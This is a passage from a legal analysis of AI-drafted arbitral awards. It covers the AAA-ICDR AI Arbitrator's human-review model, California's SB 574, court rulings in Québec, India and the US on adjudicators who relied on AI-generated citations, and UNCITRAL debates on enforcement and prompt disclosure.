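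Critics have asked which awards were used to train the system. Best Lawyers asks who won those cases and whether the pattern favours one side of the industry. If contractors won most of them, for example, the system might learn to expect contractors to win. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that awards are generally confidential and assumes the American Arbitration Association treats its own internal use as exempt. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says the training protects confidentiality.

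### Whether the human has decided

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* page says the AI does not make case decisions on its own. Under Rule R-2(c), however, both parties consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision in the case", which a human then reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The rule describes the AI's role more accurately, because a draft award has to name a winner.

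Under the test of independent judgement from *P v Q*, an arbitrator who edits this draft can still have decided the case. She seems to pass if she reads the submissions, compares them with the draft and would have rewritten it if she disagreed, but not if she reads only the draft, however much she corrects its grammar. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of independent judgement, because she might check the draft and find nothing to change, or rewrite the prose without questioning the result.

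The AI texts are harder to satisfy because they restrict which tasks arbitrators may delegate. The AI Arbitrator analyses the law and the facts and proposes an outcome. Ciarb advises arbitrators not to delegate these tasks, and the Kluwer essay on the ICC Rules would forbid delegating them even with the parties' consent. The ICC's rules would not allow a secretary to do as much either.

AAA-ICDR can argue that its arbitrator delegates nothing, because under Rule R-2(c) the parties entrust her only with reviewing and finalising a decision that the AI has already drafted. This is a good answer to the charge of breaking the parties' agreement, but it doesn't settle whether the law lets parties agree to such a mandate. It also makes the quality of her review more important, because the parties have not agreed to a decision that she signs unread.

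### What the parties see

Few arbitrations disclose as much about their use of AI as this one. The parties know that AI will draft the award before they agree to the process, they check its summaries of their own material, and they can read the association's technical overview and release notes. This disclosure goes well beyond what SVAMC's case-by-case rule requires.

But the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator made minor edits or reversed the result. The rules also make this difficult to find out later. Parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses. They may request copies of case documents, but the association decides which are privileged or confidential, and only the association may interpret the rules. A losing party that suspected the arbitrator of approving the draft without properly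 reviewing it would be in much the same position as Russia in *Yukos*.

Travers Smith suggests that parties would like to know in each case whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The association could at least publish totals without identifying anyone. If arbitrators changed the outcome in 8% of the first 200 cases, for example, parties would know that some arbitrators disagree with the AI's decisions. A figure of zero could mean excellent drafts or careless reviewers, so it would give the association a reason to investigate.

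### How a reviewer could notice a wrong result

The parties' feedback is the first safeguard, and it should work well against misread documents. If the AI summarises an invoice for $18,000 as one for $81,000, the party that sent it will probably notice. The draft also refers to the record, so the arbitrator can open the page cited for each statement.

An error in the analysis is harder to catch. In a hypothetical case, a subcontractor claims $60,000 for extra work. The contract requires a signed change order, but she has only an email from the site manager telling her to go ahead. The AI summarises the email correctly and both parties confirm the summary. Its draft then rejects the claim because nobody signed a change order, overlooking a clause that lets the site manager approve urgent work by email. Every citation in the draft is accurate. The subcontractor's lawyer would see the mistake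 at once but never sees the draft. The arbitrator will find it only by reading the contract or by going back to the lawyer's brief and noticing that the draft has left out an argument.

One remedy would be to show the parties the draft. Lisa Renee Pomerantz suggested this in a comment that ACR-GNY (2025), a New York association for dispute resolution, published before the launch. She thought the parties' comments could help the arbitrator, who would have to reread the documents anyway. California trial judges do something similar when they publish tentative rulings and hear the lawyers before making them final. If the parties saw the draft, though, the expected loser would reargue the whole case, which would take time and money. If the arbitrator then changed the result, the new loser could compare the two versions and use the differences to challenge the award.

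The fee also limits how much review the association can expect. At $500 an hour, $2,500 would buy five hours of an arbitrator's time even if the association kept none of it. That may be enough for a two-page contract and twenty invoices, but not for a large file. The arbitrator also has at most five business days after the feedback deadline unless the association grants an extension, though she can start reading earlier.

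According to Mondaq, the American Arbitration Association has published no firm guidance on how deeply the human arbitrator must review the submissions, though arbitrators do get special training. Morgan, in *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, thinks the safeguard of human review depends on how actively they scrutinise the case file. The association's May 2026 essay, *The AI Arbitrator*, addresses the fear of rubber-stamping. It takes the optimistic view that arbitrators will be extra vigilant because they are part of an important experiment. That may well be true of early cases, but it is less reassuring about later ones, and the association itself tells arbitrators that the tool will increase the volume of cases.

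The order of work also makes errors harder to notice, because the arbitrator edits the AI's list of issues and reads its analysis before writing anything of her own. Writing her own tentative result first would take perhaps an hour in a small case.

### The association's own standards

AAA-ICDR calls AI fundamental to the next century of dispute resolution in the introduction to its AAAi Standards. The AI Arbitrator best meets the disclosure provisions of those standards and the related guidance for arbitrators, and its citations to the record make checking easier. Whether it leaves room for independent judgement depends on the individual arbitrator.

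The association wrote the standards, built the tool, administers the cases, trains the reviewers and oversees all of this through its own AI Governance Committee. Its strong interest in the service's reputation should make it careful, but nobody outside the association has a defined role in checking the results.

### California's statute and enforcement abroad

California has made part of the non-delegation principle binding. Senate Bill 574, signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) describes it as the first US state law specifically on lawyers' and arbitrators' use of generative AI. The association opposed the bill, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Reed Smith (2026)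 concluded from an early version of the bill that California-based arbitrations would be unable to use the AI Arbitrator.

WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) notes that the final text does not settle where assistance ends and delegation begins. The association could argue that the parties assigned the first draft to the AI, so the arbitrator delegated nothing. But the bill's author wanted decisions made by "people, not algorithms", and a "preliminary decision" sounds very much like part of a decision-making process. Under California's Civil Code, a private agreement cannot override a law established for a public reason, so the parties' consent may not help.

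David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, told Bloomberg Government in February 2026 that a state's categorical ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute that requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*). California's law is narrower, so a conflict is less certain.

The losing party could resist enforcement abroad by arguing that no human really decided the case. The association's main protection against this is the human signature, which also addresses laws that require an arbitrator to be a natural person. The signature would probably be enough in most ordinary cases, because courts rarely check whether the person who signed made the decision. But the association concedes in its May essay that it is still an open question whether courts will enforce these awards.

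### Whether parties may consent to a machine

The AAA-ICDR keeps a human at the end of the process, so it avoids the hardest question, which is whether a court should enforce the result if two companies knowingly agree to let a machine alone decide their dispute.

The case for enforcement starts from freedom of contract. Parties may appoint an engineer with no legal training, dispense with a hearing and give up any appeal on the merits. They may also settle for any sum, with or without good reason. If they can bind themselves to the opinion of a surveyor they have never met, it is not obvious why they can't bind themselves to the output of a system they have tested. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't define arbitration, and Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that it basically requires courts to enforce agreements and awards according to their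 terms. But she considers enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award.

Supporters also compare the AI arbitrator with the options people actually have. A company owed $8,000 may find that a lawyer and an arbitrator would cost more than the debt, so without the machine it would get no decision. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who led the association until October 2026, also says several times in The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* that human decision-makers are unreliable too.

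The opposing view is that a human decision is part of what makes a process arbitration, so parties who remove it have agreed to something else. The wording of the Federal Arbitration Act gives this view some support. It lets courts annul an award for corruption or "evident partiality" in the arbitrators, and it lets arbitrators summon witnesses, which seems to assume that arbitrators are people. But Congress had no reason to consider non-human arbitrators in 1925, so the wording is weak evidence that it meant to exclude them.

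A better argument is that the state may set conditions for enforcing an award, because the winner can have a court seize the loser's assets without reconsidering the merits. The parties' consent doesn't remove all of these conditions. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), for example, the US Supreme Court held that parties cannot agree to give courts wider grounds for reviewing an award than the Act provides. A legislature could likewise decide that courts will enforce a decision almost unreviewed only if a person has taken responsibility for it. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* comes close to this view when it says that AI does not bring professional responsibility or institutional accountability in the way a human does.

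Parties can also consent without knowing what they are choosing, as a customer does by clicking through an online store's terms, unlike two construction firms that opt in after a dispute has started. Bloomberg Government reports that the association expects to expand the tool into consumer and employment disputes, where one side usually writes the contract and could also choose the AI system. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test in which researchers ran 99 disputes through different models and versions. Moving from one version to another changed 11 results, ten of them in the platform's favour. A company could run such a test before drafting its terms and pick the version that suited it, and its customers would be unlikely to know.

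The consent argument is therefore strong for businesses that knowingly choose a machine, but weak for standard terms. Even for businesses, it may not establish that the result is an award. The parties could treat the result like an accountant's binding valuation of a company's shares, which a court enforces as a term of their contract. The winner would then have to sue for breach and would lose the easier cross-border enforcement that the New York Convention gives to awards. Those drawbacks might be acceptable for a small domestic debt.

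Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls, expected public confidence to limit which decisions machines could take. In a speech to the Law Society of Scotland in June 2023, he said that machines might eventually take some decisions, starting with very minor ones. He doubted that people would ever accept a machine's decision about the welfare of a child, but thought they might come to trust machines in commercial and compensation disputes sooner than many expected. He said that the parties must know which decisions a machine takes and must always be able to appeal to a human judge.

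Vos was talking about courts, and his second condition is difficult to meet in arbitration. After an AI Arbitrator award, a party can ask the human arbitrator to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but she may not reconsider the result. Her earlier review of the draft is a partial substitute for an appeal, but the losing party cannot argue against the result at that stage because it has not yet been told the outcome.

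### Awards with little or no human involvement

Other providers have moved closer to letting AI decide cases. ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian firm, launched aiADR in August to resolve small disputes for a fixed fee in under two months. Its AI makes the legal and factual findings and reaches the decision, and a human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound before the firm releases the award. The steps resemble AAA-ICDR's, but ADR Chambers openly says that the AI makes the decision, so a losing party would find it much easier than in an AAA-ICDR case to argue that the human had not decided.

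Arbitrus, a service that a US start-up launched in 2025, goes further and offers an AI judge that decides contract disputes with no human arbitrator. It relies entirely on the argument from consent. Its customers risk a court refusing to treat the output as an award, and a losing party that does not want to pay has a strong incentive to challenge it on that ground.

### The Resolution Simulator

AAA-ICDR also sells a product that uses the same technology but raises no question of delegation. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced its Resolution Simulator for documents-only commercial and construction disputes, and Mondaq reported that it would be available in June. One party uploads its material and gets a non-binding simulated decision, produced by the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator's. The party can use it to estimate its chances, prepare a settlement offer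 or persuade its own management that the case is weaker than they think.

The simulator receives only one side's account, so its prediction may be too optimistic. It might also affect real cases, because a party could run several versions of its brief through the simulator and file the one that wins most often with the AI Arbitrator. Lawyers have always rehearsed arguments with colleagues, but this would be the first time they could rehearse with the system that writes the first draft of the award.

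Parties who want both sides heard can choose non-binding arbitration under Rule R-13 instead. The human arbitrator issues an advisory award, which neither party may cite as evidence in later proceedings. If both parties accept the award, they can write its terms into a settlement, which a court would enforce as an ordinary contract.

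## What courts do when an adjudicator relied on AI

By late 2026, few courts had ruled on an adjudicator's use of AI. In the clearest cases, the adjudicator had relied on authorities that did not exist. Those cases were fairly easy to decide because a decision based on invented law is hard to defend. A party who suspects that AI wrote an award with accurate citations has much less evidence to support a challenge.

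### The Québec award

The leading case is the Québec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). According to Mondaq, lawyers regard it as the first case anywhere in which a court annulled an award because of AI hallucinations.

Centre de Santé Osman, a company that provides residential care for adults, claimed about $1.2 million from a Montréal health authority for the period before its first resident arrived in July 2022. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under a national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, the association that represents such companies, Osman's side then had 90 days to object in writing, but ARIHQ did not object until August 2024. It argued that the 90-day limit was invalid, because Québec law gives people three years to sue for breach of contract and forbids them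 to agree on a different period.

The parties chose the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from a list of ten names. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim as late in an award dated 8 August. He supported this conclusion with five authorities:

| Authority in the award | What the court found |
|---|---|
| An article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, with a quotation | Nobody could find the article |
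| Three court decisions on contractual time limits | None existed, and each reference number led to an unrelated case |
| An arbitral award upholding a 30-day limit in a contract | It did not exist, and a similar reference led to a case about a 30-day limit in the Labour Code |

The award's other case references all appeared in its summaries of the parties' arguments, so these five were its entire legal support.

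### From the choice of arbitrator to annulment

Justice Martin Sheehan first rejected the argument that the award violated public policy. When reviewing an award on public policy grounds, a court looks at the result and may not correct the arbitrator's legal reasoning. Sheehan saw nothing objectionable in the result, because Québec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that gave a builder 120 days to notify the owner of a claim. Jeanniot could therefore have supported much the same conclusion with a real case. The point was still arguable, since another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently.

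ARIHQ and Osman also argued that the arbitration had not followed the agreed procedure, which is a ground for annulment under article 646 of Québec's Code of Civil Procedure. The other side replied that the article does not mention AI. Sheehan agreed that it does not, but held that any significant breach of the agreed procedure can justify annulment if it calls the integrity of the process into question.

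He then explained why delegation would be such a breach. Parties who choose an arbitrator can expect that person to decide. The arbitrator has to give reasons, and writing them is part of deciding because it can expose a mistaken first impression. Article 644 of the code requires arbitrators to keep their deliberations secret, a rule meant to ensure that the award reflects only their opinion. Sheehan concluded that the chosen arbitrator must draft the decision "without delegation to third parties". The arbitrator may still use clerks and research assistants, and get help with translation or citations, if she remains responsible for the drafting.

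The secrecy argument is the hardest to apply to software. The Court of Appeal was concerned about arbitrators discussing a pending case with other people, who may have opinions or interests of their own. Sheehan's concern was that an AI tool adds whatever a user enters to its database and may reveal it to others. Some public tools reuse what people type, but the contracts for many professional products forbid it.

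Sheehan's finding against Jeanniot depended on the single fact that all five authorities were false. From this he inferred that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. False citations are strong evidence that nobody checked the draft, but weaker evidence about who decided the case, because Jeanniot might have made up his mind after the hearing and then asked a chatbot for authorities. The judgment mentions no evidence from him about how he wrote the award. Even if he decided the case himself, he had not done the legal analysis that his reasons described.

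The false cases were central to the reasoning, so Sheehan thought a party could reasonably believe that a proper check would have made Jeanniot reconsider. He annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

In annulling the arbitrator's award, Sheehan relied partly on the Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines on AI, which are for judges. He also cited his own court's 2023 notice asking for human checks on AI-generated filings, but he cited no arbitration guidelines. He read the council's guidelines as forbidding judges to delegate the drafting of a decision to AI. But the passage he quoted forbids them to delegate "decision-making authority", which is narrower.

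### What Sheehan did not decide

Sheehan wrote that not every award with wrong references or AI-assisted drafting should be annulled. The result might be different if the arbitrator made minimal use of AI or used it on a less important issue. The title of Blake (2026), *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, is prudent advice for arbitrators but goes further than the ruling. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* more accurately notes that the issue was not whether AI use is itself a ground for annulment.

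The judgment doesn't settle what happens if AI drafts all the reasons and every citation is genuine. Sheehan's statement that the chosen arbitrator must do the drafting suggests a court should annul such an award, but his later acceptance of AI "as a drafting tool" suggests it might survive, at least if the arbitrator had reviewed the draft closely. He also did not say whether an arbitrator must disclose using AI. Other courts may be more relaxed about drafting, as the Dutch court was about the tribunal's assistant in *Yukos*.

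### India's rule of zero tolerance

The Indian Supreme Court took a much stricter approach in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* on 2 July 2026. The case concerned a bank that wanted to start insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed a loan. A company-law tribunal in Mumbai allowed this in August 2024, and an appeal tribunal agreed in September 2025.

The Mumbai tribunal had relied on six precedents, and the appeal tribunal listed all six in its own judgment without noticing the errors. The Supreme Court looked them up and found that three did not exist. The other three references led to real judgments, one under the wrong name, but those judgments did not contain the paragraphs that the Mumbai tribunal had quoted. The bank stated in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited any of the six and that the Mumbai tribunal had found them through its own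 research.

The Supreme Court declared that a decision based on even "an iota" of such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result. The judges compared invented precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. They set aside both decisions without expressing a view on the merits and asked the Mumbai tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks.

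This rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. It also spares the parties an argument about what influenced the judge. But it hurts the party that won. The bank had done nothing wrong, yet it had to start again almost two years after its first victory. If later courts take "an iota" literally, one false footnote on a side issue could undo a long and otherwise careful judgment. The Supreme Court did not mention arbitration, where a separate statute limits the grounds for annulling an award, so it is unclear whether the rule extends to arbitrators.

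The judges were somewhat gentler with their colleagues than with lawyers. They called it misconduct for an advocate to cite unverified AI precedents and a "serious lapse" for a judge to rely on them. They also told the Bar Council of India to set up a committee and prescribe discipline for lawyers, but gave no similar direction about judges. Four months earlier the same two judges had sounded harsher. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026) reports them as saying that a trial court's reliance on fake judgments might amount to misconduct rather than a mere error of law.

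False authorities can also reach a judge through a lawyer. In June 2025, in *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Court of Appeals of Georgia, in the United States, set aside a trial court's order in a divorce case because the order relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign. The judges who issued the two flawed federal decisions of July 2025 withdrew them, so no higher court had to rule on them.

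### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia, an American consumer, brought antitrust and warranty claims against the video game company Valve. Michael Saydah, an American Arbitration Association arbitrator, rejected all of them. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to annul the award. He had no false citations to point to, but he argued that Saydah had exceeded his powers by outsourcing the decision to AI. According to Bloomberg Government, he also complained that Saydah had combined several claims into one proceeding without consent.

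LaPaglia offered several kinds of evidence:

- **Speed.** Saydah issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays, according to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*.
- **Remarks.** Saydah had allegedly talked about using ChatGPT for writing and wanted to finish before a trip. Esports Legal News (2025) reports that he was due to leave on the day he issued the award.
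- **Facts from outside the record.** The award mentioned the game platform Roblox, a cloud partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and competition from China, none of which, LaPaglia said, was in the evidence.
- **ChatGPT's opinion.** LaPaglia's side asked ChatGPT about the award, and it answered that AI had probably written it.

The last item is close to worthless as evidence, because a chatbot has no record of what other users have generated and will offer a guess about almost any text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) calls the claim "iffy" partly for this reason. The timing also proves little, since an experienced arbitrator can write 29 pages in two weeks. Saydah's alleged remarks would show that he used ChatGPT for something, but not that he used it to decide this case.

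The outside facts are the best evidence, whether they came from a chatbot or a magazine. If Saydah relied on facts that neither side had presented, LaPaglia had no chance to answer them. A complaint limited to that point might have been stronger than the one about outsourcing, though LaPaglia would still have had to show that the facts mattered.

The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without considering any of this. The Federal Arbitration Act does not itself give anyone the right to bring such a petition in federal court, so LaPaglia needed another basis, such as a question of federal law or a dispute worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states, and his petition had neither. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court's *Badgerow* ruling also prevented the judge from looking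 through the petition to the underlying claims for a basis. Many consumer cases have the same problem because the sums are small. Those consumers would have to go to a state court, so the first American ruling on an AI-written award may well come from one.

### Grounds at the seat and abroad

A challenger has to fit a complaint about AI into grounds that lawmakers wrote for human failings. The New York Convention's list, which governs enforcement abroad, resembles the lists that many countries use for annulment at the seat:

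| Ground | Convention | Argument about AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tribunal or procedure was not what the parties agreed | Article V(1)(d) | The parties agreed that a particular person would decide | Most contracts do not mention AI |
| A party could not present its case | Article V(1)(b) | AI supplied a fact or argument that the party never saw | The party has to find it in the award and show that it mattered |
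| The award violates public policy | Article V(2)(b) | A decision that no human made offends basic justice | Courts read this narrowly, and some look only at the result |
| A court at the seat has annulled the award | Article V(1)(e) | The court there found improper delegation | It depends on the law of the seat |

In *ARIHQ*, the first ground succeeded, and the claimants withdrew the second during the hearing. The third, public policy, failed because the outcome was acceptable, although courts in some other countries can also consider seriously unfair procedure under that ground.

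The losing party has to act quickly to challenge an award at the seat. In Québec it has three months from the day it receives the award, and the limit is strict. ARIHQ and Osman filed in the last few days of that period. Three months is enough time to check five citations, but a party that learns of an arbitrator's chatbot history after that can no longer challenge the award.

A loser with assets in another country can also wait to challenge the award until the winner tries to enforce it there. Under the Convention, the court "may" refuse enforcement if one of the grounds applies, so it can still enforce an award despite a minor breach. But a party who knew about the AI use during the arbitration and did not object may have lost the right to complain, both in that court and at the seat.

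### Proving AI use without a false citation

If Jeanniot had used a better tool, his award might have cited five real cases correctly. He could have delegated just as much of the decision to it, and almost certainly nobody would have known, because the parties would have found no errors in the citations.

In *ARIHQ* the health authority argued that the court should not find AI use without expert evidence. Sheehan disagreed, because a civil claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not, and anyone could see that the references led to unrelated cases. An expert would be less help if there were no false citations. AI-detection software sometimes flags human writing, and detection is harder when an arbitrator has edited the draft. Even a reliable detector would identify only who wrote the words, a difficulty Russia also had with its linguists in *Yukos*.

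Courts have found it easier to rule when somebody explained how the decision-maker used the software. Sheehan discussed two Canadian Federal Court cases about Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that immigration officers use to view applications. The applicants argued that its use was unfair but lost because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made each decision. The immigration department could publish a description of Chinook and the officers' role. An arbitrator does not have to give the parties such a description unless a rule or order requires it, and the secrecy of deliberations gives her a reason to refuse.

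Colombia's Constitutional Court went into more detail in judgment T-323 of 2024. A judge in Cartagena had put questions to ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's medical costs and reproduced the answers in his ruling. The court held that he had not let AI replace him, because he had already reached and justified his decision before he consulted it. The court could examine this only because he had disclosed the answers, and most adjudicators who use AI leave no such record in their decisions.

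A party worried about this therefore has to act before the award. It can ask the tribunal to order that the arbitrators keep their prompts and outputs, and that a court may see them if someone challenges the award. Few tribunals would welcome such an order, but it is the only one of these methods that would detect careful delegation.

Without such records, courts mostly punish carelessness. An arbitrator who decides a case herself and lets a poor tool add one false citation runs a greater risk than one who lets an excellent tool decide everything. As models improve, they will invent fewer cases, so the kind of evidence that exposed Jeanniot will become rarer even if delegation becomes more common.

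### Whether the error has to change the result

Sheehan required some effect on the outcome, though not much. It was enough that the false cases were central and that a party could reasonably believe a proper check would have made Jeanniot think again. Sheehan did not ask whether Jeanniot would have decided differently. The Indian judges did not require any effect on the outcome.

| Situation | Under Sheehan's approach | Under the Indian rule |
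|---|---|---|
| All the authorities are false, but the result is defensible | Annulled, as in *ARIHQ* | Set aside |
| One false citation on a minor point | Probably survives | Set aside |
| AI wrote the reasons and all the authorities are real | Undecided | Outside the ruling, which concerns only fake material |

The argument for the Indian rule is that nobody, including the judge, can reliably reconstruct what the judge would have thought without a false precedent. A party who had to prove this would usually fail. Sheehan's approach fits arbitration better, because the parties have paid for a final decision and should not lose it over a trivial mistake. It also avoids most of the proof problem, because the test is how important the false material was in the written reasons, which anyone can read.

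Sheehan also said, without having to decide the point, that an appeal court might uphold a decision despite the same breach if it found no error in the result. A court with wide powers of review could thus be more forgiving than one with narrow powers, because an appeal court can work out the right answer and confirm it. A court reviewing an award is not allowed to do that, so it cannot uphold the award just because the result was right. In *ARIHQ*, the health authority may have been right about the 90-day limit, but it still has to argue the point again before a new arbitrator.

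### UNCITRAL's discussion of enforcement

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which looks after the New York Convention, held a panel on arbitrators' use of AI in New York on 16 February 2026, two months before the Québec judgment. UNCITRAL's *Colloquium on the use of artificial intelligence in dispute resolution* (2026), the event's programme, describes practice as varying widely, with some arbitrators seeking the parties' agreement before using AI, others disclosing its use in the award and some doing neither. The speakers were to consider how this might affect enforcement and what could reduce the risk.

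In *Practical Exposure to AI*, Diana Didia (2026) of AAA-ICDR wanted UNCITRAL to set out shared principles and asked it to support enforceability "without freezing innovation". She warned of an imbalance if rules restrict only arbitrators while parties use AI to simulate outcomes. Support for enforceability would benefit her organisation's AI-drafted awards. Siboe, in *Participating in UNCITRAL working group II*, recalls extensive debate about who is accountable for those awards. Siboe also reports that Sapna Jhangiani, an appeal judge in Dubai's international financial court, said AI can mimic legal reasoning but does not reason, and so must stay under meaningful human control.

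The most ambitious proposals came from Crenguta Leaua, a board member of both SVAMC and VIAC. In *UNCITRAL Colloquium on the Use of AI in Dispute Resolution*, Leaua (2026) suggested extending an arbitrator's duty of independence to include "cognitive independence" from AI, which she defined as not delegating reasoning to it. Arbitrators could promise this in the declaration of independence they sign at the start of a case. She would also let only humans decide cases that the parties want decided by fairness instead of strict law. One of her aims was to influence how courts review awards.

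A signed declaration would give a challenger a clear promise to rely on, which the challenger in *LaPaglia* lacked, but it would not help prove that the arbitrator had broken that promise. It might also encourage weak challenges, because the word "reasoning" could cover anything from a full draft award to a suggested case.

Governments are wary of giving losing parties new arguments against enforcement. During the same week, delegates discussed awards that exist only in electronic form. *UNCITRAL Working Group II Examines Enforcement Questions Surrounding Electronic Arbitral Awards* (Orangi, 2026) reports that several delegates, Israel's in particular, insisted that any guidance must not widen the Convention's grounds for refusal. The working group still approved a draft recommendation on how to interpret the Convention for electronic awards. It could one day do the same for AI, but it is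 much harder to decide whether an arbitrator made up her own mind than whether a computer file counts as an original document.

UNCITRAL has not started on such a text. In *Work programme of the Commission* (2026), its secretariat suggested in May only continued monitoring of the use of AI in arbitration and mediation. The Commission agreed in July and chose remote hearings as the subject of its next procedural guidance, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026). Until such a text exists, a court deciding whether to enforce an AI-assisted award will have to rely on the Convention's 1958 wording, its own country's case law and its own reading of *ARIHQ*.

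## Where the principles conflict

The three principles sometimes conflict in practice. An arbitrator who only reviews an AI draft may have delegated too much, and one who discloses everything she asked the tool may reveal the tribunal's deliberations. The soft-law texts rarely specify which principle should take priority, and few courts have had to choose between them.

### Reviewing a draft or redoing the work

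Suppose an arbitrator would need 40 hours to write an award, and an AI tool drafts it in ten minutes. If she reads the draft for an hour and signs it, she saves about 39 hours but has checked very little. She has certainly decided the case herself if she studies the whole file and writes out her own reasons to compare with the draft, but then she saves no time.

One view is that when an adjudicator must do the analysis herself, reviewing a machine's analysis doesn't discharge that duty, however thorough the review. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reads the Québec judgment this way, as a rule that arbitrators must not delegate the drafting of their awards to AI. Mondaq adds a practical reason for this view. A first draft tends to set the tone and substance of the final version, so a reviewer may end up closer to the draft than if she had started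 from a blank page.

Rodríguez replies that it is unrealistic to expect arbitrators to review every document and draft every word themselves, because cases keep getting bigger. An arbitrator who hands over the mechanical work has more time for the issues that decide the case. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks AI may also make decisions quicker and better, and cheaper where the tribunal charges by the hour. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer is concerned with who takes responsibility for the words and the judgement behind them, not with who drafted them.

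Which side is right depends on the task. Philippine courts tested an AI transcription tool in 2023 and 2024 and reported that it cut transcription time by 50% on average, and by up to 80% in some courts, according to the Inquirer. A stenographer can correct a transcript by listening to the recording, which is much faster than typing it from scratch. Nobody has a comparable figure for legal reasoning, and the saving there may be small, because checking an argument properly means redoing most of the thinking.

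Rodríguez's solution is for the arbitrator to decide the case and outline the decision before AI drafts anything. The arbitrator then compares the draft with a view she already holds. In the example, she might save 15 hours instead of 39. This is probably the best compromise available, but if her outline contains only results, the tool will supply fluent reasons for them whether or not good reasons exist. She should include her reasons in the outline and write the passages on the decisive issues herself.

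Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recommends human checks throughout the work, as well as a final read-through. If a tool summarises the file, builds a chronology from the summary and drafts the facts from the chronology, an omission in the summary carries through to the award, even though no later step looks wrong. The arbitrator should compare the summary with the record before the tool builds the chronology.

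Batapa-Sigue describes three kinds of human control in the Philippine framework: a person can intervene when the output appears, monitor the tool while it runs, or control when and how anyone uses it. An arbitrator who reviews a finished draft exercises only the first kind. To respect non-delegation, she also has to decide beforehand whether she may delegate the task.

### Prompts and secret deliberations

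Arbitrators normally keep their deliberations secret so that they can test ideas on each other without the parties learning who doubted what. Prompts to an AI tool can also reveal those doubts. Suppose an arbitrator asks a tool for the best arguments that the claim is out of time, halfway through the case. A claimant who saw the prompt might conclude that the arbitrator had already decided against the claim and ask for her removal, although she may have been testing a defence she was inclined to reject. If arbitrators expect the parties to read their prompts, they will write them with the parties in mind or stop asking for counterarguments.

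The case for disclosing an arbitrator's prompts is that nothing else shows which tasks the arbitrator delegated. "Find the cases on this time limit" and "Is this claim out of time?" would both appear as "legal research" in a notice, but an arbitrator who enters the second is asking the tool to decide the issue. The parties' own prompts are less private, because the tribunal can require the parties to disclose them under the template agreement in Ciarb's *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025).

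Tribunals have at least three options:

| What the tribunal does | What the parties can check | What they learn about the deliberations |
|---|---|---|
| Names the tool and the task | Where their documents went and whether the task was permitted | Very little |
| Also keeps the prompts and outputs under seal | The same, and a court could later examine the rest | Very little, unless a court opens the seal |
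| Discloses the full prompt and output | Whether the arbitrator asked for help or for an answer | Possibly her doubts and her tentative view |

An arbitrator who discloses which AI tool they used, and for what task, hardly compromises secrecy and may even protect it. Gleiss Lutz, a law firm, reads the Québec judgment as meaning that entering confidential information into an AI tool breaches that secrecy. If that is right, the parties need to know which tool the arbitrator used.

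*AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms* (Saluja and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a panel discussion in which practitioners disagreed about how far disclosure should go. Alexander Fenner, a lawyer at Boeing, saw little benefit in a tribunal using AI without informing the parties. Michele Sonen of the legal research company Jus Mundi also wanted tribunals to disclose their use of AI, but she was wary of a mandatory institutional rule and considered data security more important.

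American courts have faced a similar question about lawyers' prompts. A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration* reports that a federal court in northern California treated prompts written by counsel as work product, preparatory material that an opponent normally can't demand. A party partly lost that protection where it used the outputs offensively. A federal court in New York held that documents generated with AI had neither work-product protection nor attorney-client privilege.

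Something like the Californian approach might work for arbitrators. Prompts would stay secret if the arbitrator used the tool only to test her thinking, but if she put its output into the award, a court could examine the prompt behind that passage. The deliberations would be over by then, so examining the prompt could not disrupt them. The tribunal would have to keep its prompts and outputs, which is the middle option in the table.

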